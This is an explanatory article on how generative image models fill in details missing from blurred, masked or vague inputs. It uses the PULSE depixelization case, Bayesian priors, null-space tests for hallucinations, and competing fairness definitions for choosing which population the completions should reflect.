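# Whose Priors Fill the Gaps When Generative Models Complete Ambiguous Inputs

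## How an incomplete picture gets completed

Generative models are programs that learn from a large collection of pictures, recordings or texts and then produce new ones that resemble it. People also use them to sharpen a blurred photograph, fill a hole in a picture, or carry out a written request that leaves most of the details open. These inputs are underdetermined, meaning that several quite different originals could have produced each one, and the model supplies the rest from what it learned in training. The full image, text or recording it produces is called a completion. A completion can agree with everything in the input and still show a person of a different race, sex or age from the one in the original.

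In a well-known case from June 2020, a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of former US president Barack Obama to Face Depixelizer, an online tool by the programmer Denis Malimonov that ran PULSE, an algorithm from Duke University. Most people could still recognise Obama in the pixelated photograph, but the tool returned a sharp portrait of a white man. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) described the result as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning researcher, ran the code on his own computer to check that the picture was genuine. His own photograph and one of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, and Vice reported the same for the actress Lucy Liu. Malimonov fairly described the method when he told Vice that the network "is only trying to guess how a person should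 look".

### How PULSE produces a face

PULSE performs super-resolution, which means producing a detailed image from a small or blurred one. At most, it turns a 16×16-pixel image into a 1,024×1,024 one, or 4,096 output pixels for each input pixel. The detail comes from StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia researchers built in 2018 and trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network. One neural network makes faces, a second classifies images as generated or real, and the first improves until the second can no longer distinguish them. After training, the generator turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. Small changes to the numbers change the face only slightly, so a program can search for a face by adjusting them.

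Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, set up the search as follows.

1. The program picks a latent vector at random, and StyleGAN generates the face that belongs to it.
2. The program shrinks this face to the size of the input and measures how far the two small pictures differ, pixel by pixel. This difference is the "downscaling loss".
3. It shifts the latent vector slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, generates a new face and compares again. A hundred rounds take about five seconds on one graphics processor.
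4. If the last face shrinks to the input within a small tolerance, the program returns it. Otherwise it should report that it found no image.

Another constraint keeps the results realistic. Without it, the search would drift towards vectors unlike any used in StyleGAN's training, and the outputs would stop looking like faces. Random vectors with this many dimensions nearly all lie close to the surface of a sphere, so the program searches only on that surface. StyleGAN feeds 18 copies of one vector into its successive layers, but Menon and colleagues had to let the copies differ slightly, with a penalty for the differences, before the search could find faces that matched.

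The procedure uses the blurred photograph only for comparison, and no step looks for the person who was in front of the camera. Obama's real portrait would pass the test because it shrinks to the input, but so would many other faces, "probably millions" according to the artist Mario Klingemann in The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). When Menon and colleagues started the search from different random vectors, they got visibly different people whose portraits all shrank to the same thumbnail. Before the episode, Duke University had warned in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), that the system cannot identify anyone.

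Some of the faces that circulated may not have matched their inputs, because the first public version of the code left out the check in step 4 and returned a face whether or not the search had succeeded.

### What the authors then said about bias

After the episode, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper, along with a model card, a short structured document describing a model's purpose, testing and limitations. The card limits the face version of PULSE to use "purely as an art project" and rules out identification. The card also helps explain why they missed the skew. They had tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity photographs that was the accepted benchmark for face super-resolution. The set is almost 90% white, and the search never failed on it. Damian told The Register that a test set with more people of colour would have exposed the problem.

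The card reports a second test, on FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. With 100 photographs per subgroup and five runs on each, the search found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic people. These rates measure very little of what people complained about. A run counts as a success if the program finds any face that shrinks correctly, so a run that turns a Black man into a white one can count. White people had the second-lowest success rate of the seven racial groups, which suggests how far the measure is from the complaint. The card acknowledges that the measure leaves out the diversity of the faces found.

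Joni Salminen and colleagues found that 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated looked white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. Menon and colleagues cited these figures and concluded that PULSE inherits the imbalance, but other researchers disputed this.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The 72.6% describes what StyleGAN generates without an input photograph. It reflects the model's prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each possible original before it receives the input.

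Write x for a possible original and y for the input. The degradation is the process that loses information on the way from x to y, such as shrinking, blurring or masking. The likelihood, p(y|x), is how probable the observed input is if x were the true original. Combining it with the prior, p(x), gives the posterior, p(x|y), the probability of each possible original once the input is known. Bayes' rule states how to combine them:

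p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We multiply each candidate's likelihood by its prior, then scale the products so they add up to one.

For pictures, the likelihood is often simple. Faye, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging data-driven priors via the score function for posterior sampling*, write the degradation as y = Ax + n, where A shrinks, blurs or masks the original picture x, and n is random noise. The likelihood of a candidate x then depends only on how closely its degraded version, Ax, matches the input y, and it falls as the squared difference between them grows. In PULSE, the downscaling loss serves as this likelihood, and StyleGAN's range of faces stands in for the prior.

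Now take two candidates, x₁ and x₂, that shrink to exactly the same thumbnail. Their likelihoods are equal and cancel out:

p(x₁|y) / p(x₂|y) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

The input fits these two completions equally well, so the prior alone determines which is more probable. A better camera would make the likelihoods differ, but a better search through the same thumbnail would not.

Older restoration software used priors that engineers wrote by hand, such as a preference for smooth areas separated by few edges. This kind of rule contains no information about what faces look like. Faye and colleagues describe how priors that neural networks learn from collections of images replaced hand-written rules, because those rules miss much of the structure of natural pictures. Learned priors produce far more convincing detail, but that detail depends on who appears in the collection.

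### Super-resolution, inpainting and editing as one problem

Many tasks for image models fit this scheme with a different A. In super-resolution, A merges each block of pixels into one. In inpainting, which fills in a masked or missing region, A deletes the pixels under the mask and leaves the others unchanged. Faye and colleagues run the same sampling algorithm on both tasks and change little besides A. Inpainting is the starker case because the likelihood does not depend on the pixels under the mask. The visible surroundings affect the filling only through the prior, which makes some fillings more plausible than others next to a given ear or collar.

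This kind of completion has reached ordinary phones. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* shows an image of a distant deer at 100× zoom that a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise, completed on the device. According to Android Authority, Google confirmed that it does not use the model on people in the scene.

*Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys instruction-guided editing, which changes an existing image to follow a written request. One approach, used in *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026), treats editing as inpainting. The program masks the region to change and refills it using a prior that depends on the text, so different words lead to different fillings. A request to put someone in a doctor's coat leaves open the cut of the coat, the badge and the room behind. If the mask covers the face, or the editor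 redraws the whole picture, the editor has to fill in the face too.

Editing fits the scheme less neatly than restoration does because there is no true original to compare the result with. *Image Modeling* (2026) puts restoration and text-to-image generation in one probabilistic framework, but notes that restoration works back through a degradation, whereas a text-to-image model learns p(x|y) directly, where y is the written request. Learning p(x|y) directly does not remove the prior. If 80% of the training pictures that fit a request show men, a model that has learned its training data accurately will show men 80% of the time for that request.

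### An example with 1,000 people

The prior and the likelihood can favor different answers, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a camera blurs the faces of 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. In the blurred photographs, 60% of the people in B look "B-like", and so do 30% of the people in A.

| | Photo looks B-like | Any other photo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 240 | 560 | 800 |
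| From group B | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| All | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
| Probability of A | 2/3 | 7/8 | 4/5 |

A B-like photograph is twice as common among people in B as among people in A, but 240 of the 360 such photographs come from A. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of A. A B-like appearance halves them to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, while any other appearance raises them to 7 to 1, a probability of 7/8. B becomes the more likely group only when an appearance is more than four times as common in B as in A.

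*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using noisy pictures of pets. The population was 80% dogs and 20% cats, and a cat was at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given picture. So even the most cat-like picture had at least a 2/3 probability of showing a dog.

These results assume that the model's prior matches the population. If the training data had been 95% A, the model would assign a probability of about 90% to the same B-like photograph coming from A, even though the photograph and the 1,000 people were unchanged.

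### From probabilities to a single picture

Bayes' rule gives a probability for every candidate, but the user of a photo tool usually wants one image. There are three common ways to get a single image from these probabilities. For simplicity, each group in the example stands for a single face.

- The most-likely rule always outputs the completion with the highest posterior probability, which here is the A face for every photograph, B-like or not.
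- The average weights each candidate by its posterior probability and blends them, so that a B-like photograph yields a mixture of two parts A and one part B.
- Posterior sampling draws a completion at random, each with its posterior probability, so that a B-like photograph yields the A face two times in three and the B face one time in three.

Many systems produce averages as a side effect of their training. Menon and colleagues show that a program minimizing squared pixel error does best by producing the weighted average of all the realistic images that shrink to the input. Strands of hair and skin texture fall in different places in those images, so averaging blurs them. At eightfold enlargement, FSRNet, an earlier system whose outputs tend towards this average, came closer to the true pixels than Menon and colleagues' PULSE, which takes its faces from a generator. FSRNet scored 25.93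 on a standard accuracy scale, against 22.01 for PULSE. Forty human raters still preferred PULSE, giving it 3.60 out of 5 against 2.77 for FSRNet. They gave the genuine photographs 3.74, only slightly more than PULSE's generated faces.

PULSE follows none of the three rules exactly. It returns whichever matching face its search reaches from a random starting point, and nothing guarantees that faces appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A method's name also doesn't settle which rule it follows. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) examines diffusion posterior sampling, a restoration method whose name implies that it draws at random. The method's outputs for a given input varied little, and the paper's hypothesis is that it comes closer to the most-likely rule. Running a system a few dozen times on one input is a better way to learn how it behaves than relying on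 its name.

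## Testing what the input settles and what the model supplies

Repeated runs show how a system behaves on an input, but not which parts of its output the input required. To find that out, an auditor has to analyze the degradation that produced the input. In the formula y = Ax + n, y is the input, x is the original, A is the degradation and n is noise. Some changes to x alter Ax and therefore affect the input. The changes that leave Ax unchanged make up the null space of A.

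### The null space

Suppose A replaces a block of four pixels with its average brightness. A block of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a flat block of 25, 25, 25 and 25 both average 25. They differ by −15, −5, +5 and +15, which add up to zero, so the difference lies in the null space of A. No person or software can tell from the average alone which block it came from.

Any picture splits in this way into a part that the input fixes (here the flat block of 25s) and a null-space part (here −15, −5, +5 and +15). *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (2022) presents a restoration method that copies the fixed part from the input and uses a diffusion model to fill in only the null-space part.

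The model can supply nearly everything in the completed image. Shrinking a 1,024×1,024 face 32 times per side keeps one value for every 1,024. Most ways of filling in the other 1,023 look like static, so the number of missing values overstates the range of realistic pictures. That range is still wide, and *Explorable Super Resolution* (Bahat and Michaeli, 2019) points out that the sharp images matching one small input may differ in meaning as well as in texture.

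A model hallucinates when its output adds plausible detail that the original did not contain or loses detail that it did contain. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artifacts that a viewer can often spot in the output alone from plausible details that a viewer can detect only by comparing the output with the original. Auditors usually don't have the original, so they need tests that work without it, and four are available.

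### Degrading the output again

The simplest test is to apply A to the output and compare the result with the input. PULSE ran this check as part of its search. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because a difference larger than the noise means the model has overridden the evidence.

Gandikota and Chandramouli (2024), in *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution*, let users guide how the model fills in missing detail with a written prompt. From one face image reduced to 1/16 of its width and height, they produced an elderly smiling man, a man with curly hair and a man with glasses, all consistent with that input. With a neutral prompt, every method in their main comparison matched its inputs to better than 45 decibels, a typical error below 0.6% of the brightness range.

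A program can guarantee that any picture passes the test by removing the part that A preserves and substituting the part that the input fixes. In one of Gandikota and Chandramouli's runs, the model had settled on a T-shirt, and the output was a blurry version of the input laid over a picture of T-shirts. So when a developer reports that outputs agree with their inputs, the agreement may reflect this substitution rather than accuracy. The result also depends on using the right A. A faithful output can fail if the camera sharpened and compressed the photograph but the auditor assumes it was only shrunk.

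### Running the model again with other seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. The auditor runs the model on one input with many seeds, discards outputs that fail the first test, and records which attributes vary. If some outputs show a man and others a woman, the input does not settle the person's sex for this model. An average of many people's faces is a useful input because it leaves almost everything about the person open.

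An attribute that never varies across outputs is harder to interpret, because either the input or the model could be fixing it. Gandikota and Chandramouli found that two samplers using a model trained only on faces gave "limited diversity", while text prompts produced other ages, genders and races that also fit the inputs. A model that follows the most-likely rule always gives the same answer for a given input, and some samplers miss alternatives that their own prior allows.

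The number of runs also matters. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, a photograph that does not look B-like still has a 1 in 8 chance of showing someone from group B. Ten draws from a perfect posterior sampler would include no one from group B about 26% of the time, and thirty draws about 2% of the time.

### Giving one input to models trained on different data

In *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) kept the input and the algorithm fixed and changed only the prior. The input was the radio-telescope data behind the 2019 picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The telescopes record so little that infinitely many images fit the data. For the priors, they trained one diffusion model on everyday objects, two on different kinds of black-hole simulation, and one on celebrity faces. The table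 gives their measurements for one of the four observation days, with sizes in microarcseconds.

| Training images | Ring diameter | Ring width | Brightness of center relative to ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 0.07 |
| Fluid simulations | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 0.02 |
| Simplified crescent models | 42.6 ± 2.3 | 19.7 ± 4.2 | 0.25 |
| Celebrity faces | 41.7 ± 8.1 | 15.1 ± 6.6 | 0.09 |

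All four models produced a ring of about the same diameter, even the one trained on faces, which formed the ring from an eye, so the ring evidently comes from the data. Its width and the darkness of its center depended on the training images. All four outputs fitted the data acceptably, so the first test could not have distinguished between them.

The experiment also shows that rerunning a model with other seeds can understate how much the input leaves open. The models trained on simulations gave less varied outputs than the one trained on everyday objects, though they had no more evidence. On the day with the fewest observations, the everyday-object model's outputs varied more than on any other day, but those of the two simulation models did not, despite the missing data.

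Disagreement between models is better evidence than agreement. When Feng and colleagues split the fluid simulations into two halves and trained a model on each, the results hardly differed. Hosseini and Huang (2026), in *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, prove a bound that points the same way:

W₁(posterior, posterior′) ≤ C × W₂(prior, prior′)

W₁ and W₂ are versions of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. C depends on the input and the likelihood. Under the conditions of the proof, similar priors therefore give similar answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Two face models trained on collections that are both 90% white may both produce a white face only because their priors are similar. Comparing two commercial products raises a different problem, because they differ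 in architecture and sampling as well as training data.

### Changing an attribute and degrading both versions

In the remaining test, the auditor takes a full picture, which can be the completion, edits one attribute, then degrades both versions and compares them. Suppose noise can shift each stored value by up to 1.5. If the edit moves a block's average from 25 to 27, a reading of 26 could have come from either version, so this block cannot settle the attribute. If the edit moves the average to 29, no reading fits both. In general, two originals can produce the same input only if their degraded versions differ by no more than twice the noise limit.

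One realistic edit that stays within this margin proves that the input leaves the attribute open. An edit that exceeds the margin does not prove that the input settles the attribute, because another change may compensate. For example, lightening a person's skin raises the block averages, but dimmer lighting lowers them again. To show that a thumbnail settles skin tone, an auditor has to rule out such combinations.

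Text-guided super-resolution can help test whether an input is compatible with a given attribute. The user requests the attribute, forces the output to match the input, and inspects the result. Gandikota and Chandramouli note that when the requested object cannot be in the picture, the output has severe artifacts or looks unrealistic. Such flaws are useful evidence against the attribute, but a model that draws some groups badly could produce the same artifacts for a correct request.

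### Hallucination maps

In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) had already used the null space to locate errors. They split a completed medical scan into its two parts and map the errors in each.

The measurement-space map subtracts what can be calculated directly from the input from the part of the output that the input should determine. It shows the first test's result as an image and doesn't require the original. The null-space map does, because it subtracts the original's null-space part from the output's. If the original block was 40, 30, 20, 10 and the model returned 10, 20, 30, 40, the measurement-space map is blank, since both blocks average 25. The null-space map shows −30, −10, +10, +30. Bhadra and colleagues also allow the null space to include features that the scanner records too weakly to recover reliably through the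 noise.

An ordinary error map would show the same numbers for this block, but in a real scan it also picks up noise and mistakes in the scanner model. In one brain scan, measurement noise caused three reconstruction methods to show the same false structure, which appeared in the error map but not among the marked regions of the null-space map.

Bhadra and colleagues then trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains and tested it on adults and on children with epilepsy. It hallucinated little on the adults' scans but produced false structures on the children's, where its maps looked about as bad as those of two methods that learn nothing from training images. The children's scans also came from different machines, so age may not be the only cause.

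*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), which presents a rival detection tool, objects that the maps require decomposing A, which is difficult, and that there is no general rule for how large a value must be to count as a hallucination. Needing the original is the greater obstacle for anyone auditing a finished picture.

### Limits that hold for every model

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, study what any model could achieve with a given input, so they don't need the original. They assume a known degradation, noise that never exceeds a fixed limit, and a set of realistic originals, which in practice is a collection of examples. The feasible set of an input contains every realistic original that could have produced it. Its diameter, D, is the distance between the two members that differ most. They prove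 three results about D.

- Every model has a worst-case error of at least D/2 on some original in the feasible set.
- If a model's outputs are realistic and match the input to within the noise, its error never exceeds D.
- Take any size below D/2. If a model meets both of those conditions and its outputs for the input differ from one another by no more than that size, it hallucinates a detail of that size for some original in the feasible set. A model with realistic outputs that barely change under noise does so too.

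The first result follows from geometry. If two originals a distance D apart can produce the same input, any output must be at least D/2 from one of them. All three results describe the worst case, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model errs or to tell whether a particular output is wrong. They also depend on how the auditor measures distance. Iagaru and colleagues measure it over a region of interest, because an average over the whole picture can hide a difference in a small but important detail.

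The choice of realistic originals matters just as much, because if the auditor's collection leaves out a group of people, D will be too small and the input will seem to settle more than it does.

In an experiment on the effect of noise, Iagaru and colleagues trained a network to enlarge shrunken handwritten digits, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had the same small version, so D was zero. The network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training. With noise, different digits could produce the same input, and hallucinations appeared. At the higher of two noise levels, the network restored a 4 as a 9. Leaving digits out of training did no visible harm as long as the input settled which digit it was.

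### Checking a single detail

A program can estimate D by searching a collection for the two most different originals that fit the input. The estimate tends to be too low because any collection is finite. The search worked on small patches of satellite images but failed on a collection of more than 16,500 brain-scan images, where even the closest pairs were too different to share an input.

Iagaru and colleagues therefore offer a manual method, which requires A to be known and linear, as it is for shrinking and masking.

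1. Check that the output looks realistic and matches the input when degraded.
2. Copy a detail from another image into the output, or cover an existing detail with a plain area.
3. Keep only the null-space part of this change, so that the degraded picture stays the same, and blend the edges.
4. Have an expert look at the result. If it is realistic and means something different, the input cannot settle whether the detail was there. If the detail has fallen apart, the input contains evidence about it.

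Iagaru and colleagues tried this on brain scans, using simulated measurements from a scan eight times faster. A pineal cyst pasted in this way still looked real. They then computed the measurements that a patient with this cyst would have produced and gave them to a standard reconstruction network, but the cyst was missing from its output. The network also missed blood vessels that they had added. Step 3 badly distorted a larger mass, because much of it would have shown up in the measurements. A model whose output matches the input could not have falsely added that mass, though the researchers were unsure whether the altered scan still looked realistic.

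They also swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 usable pairs. The network's worst-case error was usually above D/2 but of the same order of magnitude, so the limit gives a fair idea of the errors to expect.

Iagaru and colleagues did not test faces, but their method should carry over to a face image shrunk by a known factor, with a different eye shape or hairline in place of the cyst. For a security-camera still with unknown blur and compression, the auditor would first have to estimate A, and an error in that estimate could make the input appear to settle a detail that it leaves open.

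## Choosing which population the filled-in detail should reflect

If an input leaves a person's race, sex or age open, analyzing the input further cannot determine the missing detail, so someone has to choose which population it should reflect. An auditor needs to know that choice before measuring anything, because the same pictures can score well against one target population and badly against another.

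In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) build a tool for text-to-image models that lets the user set a target mix of people for a request such as "a doctor". The target can be equal shares, US statistics, worldwide statistics or the user's own figures. The tool writes versions of the request that name a group, runs them in the chosen proportions, and scores the pictures by summing the squared differences between each group's share of the pictures and its target share. Nizam and Davis do not say which target is right, and they expect people to disagree about it. *FairGen* (2025) presents a way to steer an image generator towards any chosen mix, and it also leaves open what a fair mix would be.

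Restoring a photograph is harder because each output has to match an original. A system can produce the right number of faces from each group and still give many people a face from another group.

### Three rules for the same 1,000 people

In the earlier example, 240 of the 800 people in group A and 120 of the 200 people in group B had B-like photographs. The table shows how many people keep their group under three rules.

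| Rule | A kept as A | B kept as B | Outputs showing B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-likely rule | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0 | 80% |
| Posterior sampling | 650 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 200 | 70% |
| Posterior sampling with equal weights for A and B | 436 of 800 | 109 of 200 | 473 | 54.5% |

Posterior sampling gives a B face to 40 + 10 = 50 of the people in B and to 80 + 70 = 150 of the people in A. The equal-weights rule samples the same way but treats A and B as equally common. This raises the chance of a B face from 1/3 to 2/3 for a B-like photograph and from 1/8 to 4/11 for any other.

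The most-likely rule is the most accurate of the three, and it achieves this by never showing anyone from B. The score that Nizam and Davis use, where lower is better, can favor either of the other two rules, depending on the target population. Posterior sampling scores 0 and equal weighting scores 0.149 when the target is the actual population of 80% A and 20% B. They score 0.18 and 0.001, respectively, when the target is equal shares. A developer who picked the target after seeing the outputs could make either rule look better.

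### Matching the population

Jalal and colleagues define proportional representation (PR) as each group having the same share of the outputs as of the originals. Posterior sampling achieves this in the example, where 200 of the originals and 200 of the outputs show people from B.

Proportional representation (PR) alone is a weak condition. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, describe a system that restores every white face as white, every Black face as Asian and every Asian face as Black. If the three groups are the same size, each group's share stays the same, so PR holds even though the system restores every Black and Asian face as the wrong race.

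Conditional proportional representation (CPR) is stricter, because the shares have to match for each possible input. A third of the people with B-like photographs belong to B, so a third of the outputs for those photographs must show B. For the other photographs the share is an eighth. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot do this, so CPR requires some randomness.

Jalal and colleagues defend CPR as equal treatment of individuals. Every original that could have produced the input can appear, with a chance proportional to its probability. A user who gets a face from the wrong group can also run the program again. In the example, a person from B would need three runs on average to get a B face from a B-like photograph, and eight from any other photograph.

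Posterior sampling achieves CPR without any information about groups. It draws each picture with its posterior probability, so the chance of drawing a picture from any group equals that group's posterior probability, however the group is defined. Jalal and colleagues call this property obliviousness, and they prove that no other method achieves CPR for every grouping. A method that gives every possible set of pictures the right probability is sampling from the posterior. A method that has to satisfy CPR for only one grouping could pick each group with the right probability and then return the same face for everyone in it.

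CPR also makes errors symmetric, so that as many people change from A to B as from B to A (150 each way in the example). Given the input, the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, so the original is as likely to be A and the output B as the reverse.

The main objection is that this symmetry gives the smaller group a higher error rate. The group-change rate is the share of a group's originals whose completions land in another group. With 150 errors in each group, it is 75% for group B but less than 19% for group A. Jalal and colleagues concede that this imbalance always occurs with two groups of different sizes. They reply that obliviousness protects people whom no one has thought to label, including groups without the power to get a developer's attention.

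### Whose population counts

Jalal and colleagues use "proportional representation" to mean that outputs match the demographics of the people whose pictures go into the system. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term for matching outside statistics, such as US labor figures, and uses "demographic parity" for equal shares for each group. A developer who reports proportional representation should therefore say which population the outputs match.

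Posterior sampling achieves CPR only for the population in the model's prior. If the training data were 95% A and the program restored the same 1,000 photographs, only about 53 outputs would show B. About 186 people in B would be restored as A and 39 in A as B, so the errors would no longer be symmetric.

Using the population of all users still leaves a choice between one pooled prior and a separate prior for each country. For example, the tool might sell equally well in two countries, one with 80% A and 20% B and the other with the shares reversed. With separate priors, a B-like photograph has a 1/3 chance of becoming a B face in the first country and an 8/9 chance in the second. With one pooled prior, A and B have equal weights, and the first country gets 473 B faces per 1,000 people instead of 200. PR then holds for all users together but fails in both countries. Separate priors make PR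 hold in each country, but the same photograph then gives different results in the two countries, and a visitor gets the prior of the country they are visiting.

For written requests there are no originals to count, so the population has to come from elsewhere. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) calls choosing this reference population a main challenge. It could be a deliberately balanced set of photographs, a national census, labor statistics, or United Nations or World Bank figures. The paper also argues that the choice should depend on the request. People may want equal numbers of men and women for "CEO", but Google's Gemini drew criticism for showing German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. A model should also not be penalized for showing only men when asked for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup.

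When no statistics exist for a request, such as "a smiling person", the tool by Nizam and Davis defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets something else.

Real statistics are a problematic target because they reflect how people were treated in the past. Labor figures for doctors depend on who could get into medical school. Likewise, a program for sharpening police footage would take its population from the people police film. Matching such a population may be accurate, but it passes the same imbalance on to the next viewer.

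### Equal success for every group

Representation demographic parity (RDP), which Jalal and colleagues also define, holds when all groups have the same group-change rate. Its appeal is that a person from B who uploads a photograph is as likely to get a B face as a person from A is to get an A face. Laszkiewicz and colleagues think RDP suits a program that compresses images and later restores them, since it should preserve content equally well for everyone. They prefer PR for producing synthetic training data, where the overall mix matters more than any single face. They also advise against dropping either measure entirely.

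Jalal and colleagues prove that, for any set of non-overlapping groups, some choice of weights makes posterior sampling satisfy RDP. With two groups the weights are equal, as in the table's last row, where both groups keep 54.5% of their members.

That row fails PR, and the failure is unavoidable whenever one group is a majority and the system makes mistakes. Let p be the majority's share of the originals and r the rate at which every group comes back as itself. The majority loses a share p(1 − r) of all outputs to other groups. To satisfy PR, it has to gain as much from their errors. The other groups make up 1 − p of the originals, so even if all their errors land in the majority, it gains only (1 − p)(1 − r). PR therefore needs:

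p(1 − r) ≤ (1 − p)(1 − r)

If r is below 1, dividing both sides by 1 − r gives p ≤ 1 − p, which is false when p is above one half. In the example, A loses 364 people and can gain at most 91. If A and B had 500 people each, posterior sampling would satisfy both conditions.

The drawback of RDP in the example is that 364 people from A get a B face and overall accuracy falls from 70% to 54.5%. A defender of RDP can answer that overall accuracy is a poor guide, since the most-likely rule has the highest overall accuracy but gets everyone in B wrong.

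A more serious problem is that RDP doesn't require any particular success rate. A program that gave every person a face from the wrong group would satisfy it, because the success rate would be zero for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "levelling down" when a system becomes equal by making some or all groups worse off, and argues that researchers rarely measure or report enough to justify it. Even the 54.5% in the table is lower than necessary, since a program that returned a B face for every B-like photograph and for one in eleven of the others would give 63.6% of each group a face from their own group. An RDP target therefore also needs a minimum success rate.

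### Equal shares when the input says nothing

Laszkiewicz and colleagues add a condition for inputs that carry no information about a person's race. They think the completions of such an input should not favor any race, so each should appear equally often.

Giving the groups equal shares does conflict with CPR. An input without information leaves the prior unchanged, so in a population that is 80% A, posterior sampling would return A faces 80% of the time. Over 1,000 such inputs, it would get the group right for 680 people, compared with 500 under equal shares. A supporter of equal shares can reply that the extra 180 come entirely from guessing the larger group more often, and that the viewer learns nothing from those guesses about the person in the picture.

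What each group gets under equal shares also depends on how the groups are divided. Laszkiewicz and colleagues use FairFace, whose seven racial labels include East Asian and Southeast Asian. With equal shares, those two groups together get 29% of the outputs. Merging them into one label would reduce that to 17%.

An auditor also has to check that the input contains no information about the attribute being audited. Laszkiewicz and colleagues made their test inputs by averaging photographs of people with the same racial label and shrinking the result to 4×4 pixels. These averages may still contain some information about skin tone.

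### Equal closeness to real images

Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024) object in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* that under RDP, PR and CPR, a completion is either entirely right or entirely wrong. In their example, blurred pictures always reveal whether the animal is a cat or a dog. A program that returns varied, realistic cats for the cats but the same dog picture for every dog satisfies all three conditions, even though it is useless for dogs.

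For each group, they instead measure the distance between the whole distribution of real images and the whole distribution of completions the program produces for that group. They call this distance the group perceptual index, and perceptual fairness (PF) holds when it is the same for every group. The program with one dog picture violates PF because its dogs are much further from real dogs than its cats are from real cats.

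One possible measure is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a group's distance is 0.2, at least 80% of its completions fall within the range of its real images, and at least 80% of its real images fall within the range of its completions. RDP doesn't capture the second of these.

Ohayon and colleagues also tested the measures with an attack that altered the inputs to a face restorer so that its outputs looked over 70 years old. When they attacked the inputs for the non-Asian group, the share of faces that kept their ethnicity did not reveal the attack, but the group's distance from real images did.

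PF has limits of its own, and Ohayon and colleagues prove two of them. Their second theorem shows that two groups cannot both have a distance of zero if the degradation makes them overlap more than their original images do. For group A to have a distance of zero, every input that someone from A could have produced must lead to an A image. The same goes for group B, so an input that could have come from either group would have to lead to both an A image and a B image, which is impossible.

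Their third theorem applies when one group is a majority and the outputs as a whole are distributed exactly like real images. If any group's distance is above zero, PF measured by total variation is then impossible. The reason is that deviations have to cancel out. If the completions for A contain too few A faces, those for B must contain too many, or the overall distribution would be wrong. With two groups, this gives:

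share of A × distance of A = share of B × distance of B

In the 1,000-person example, each group is represented by a single face, so the total variation distance equals the group-change rate. Posterior sampling gives a distance of 0.1875 for A and 0.75 for B. B's distance is four times A's because A has four times as many people. Equal weights bring both distances to 0.4545 and satisfy PF, but then 473 outputs show B, so the overall distribution is wrong.

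Like RDP, PF can hold even when the outputs are poor, since a program that returned static for everyone would be equally far from real images of every group. A small distance also doesn't show that individuals got their own faces back. A program could reach a distance of zero for women by ignoring the input photograph and returning an image of a random real woman each time. PF is best used as a check on quality and variety, alongside a measure of how closely each output matches its original.

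### Who defines the groups

RDP can hold for one list of groups and fail for another. Suppose 60% of white, South Asian and East Asian people are reconstructed as members of their own group, so RDP holds for these three groups. Suppose 10% of South Asians are also reconstructed as East Asian, and 10% of East Asians as South Asian. If an auditor counts all Asians as one group, those errors become successes, and the rate for Asians rises to 70%, against 60% for white people. Lowering the Asian rate to 60% would break RDP for the original three groups.

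Jalal and colleagues prove that RDP can hold for both lists only if the system never confuses South and East Asians. The same argument applies to any two originals that a system confuses, because an auditor can always place them in two subgroups of a larger group, so only perfect reconstruction satisfies RDP for every grouping. PF depends less on the list than RDP, but Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge that PF cannot guarantee fairness for every grouping at once.

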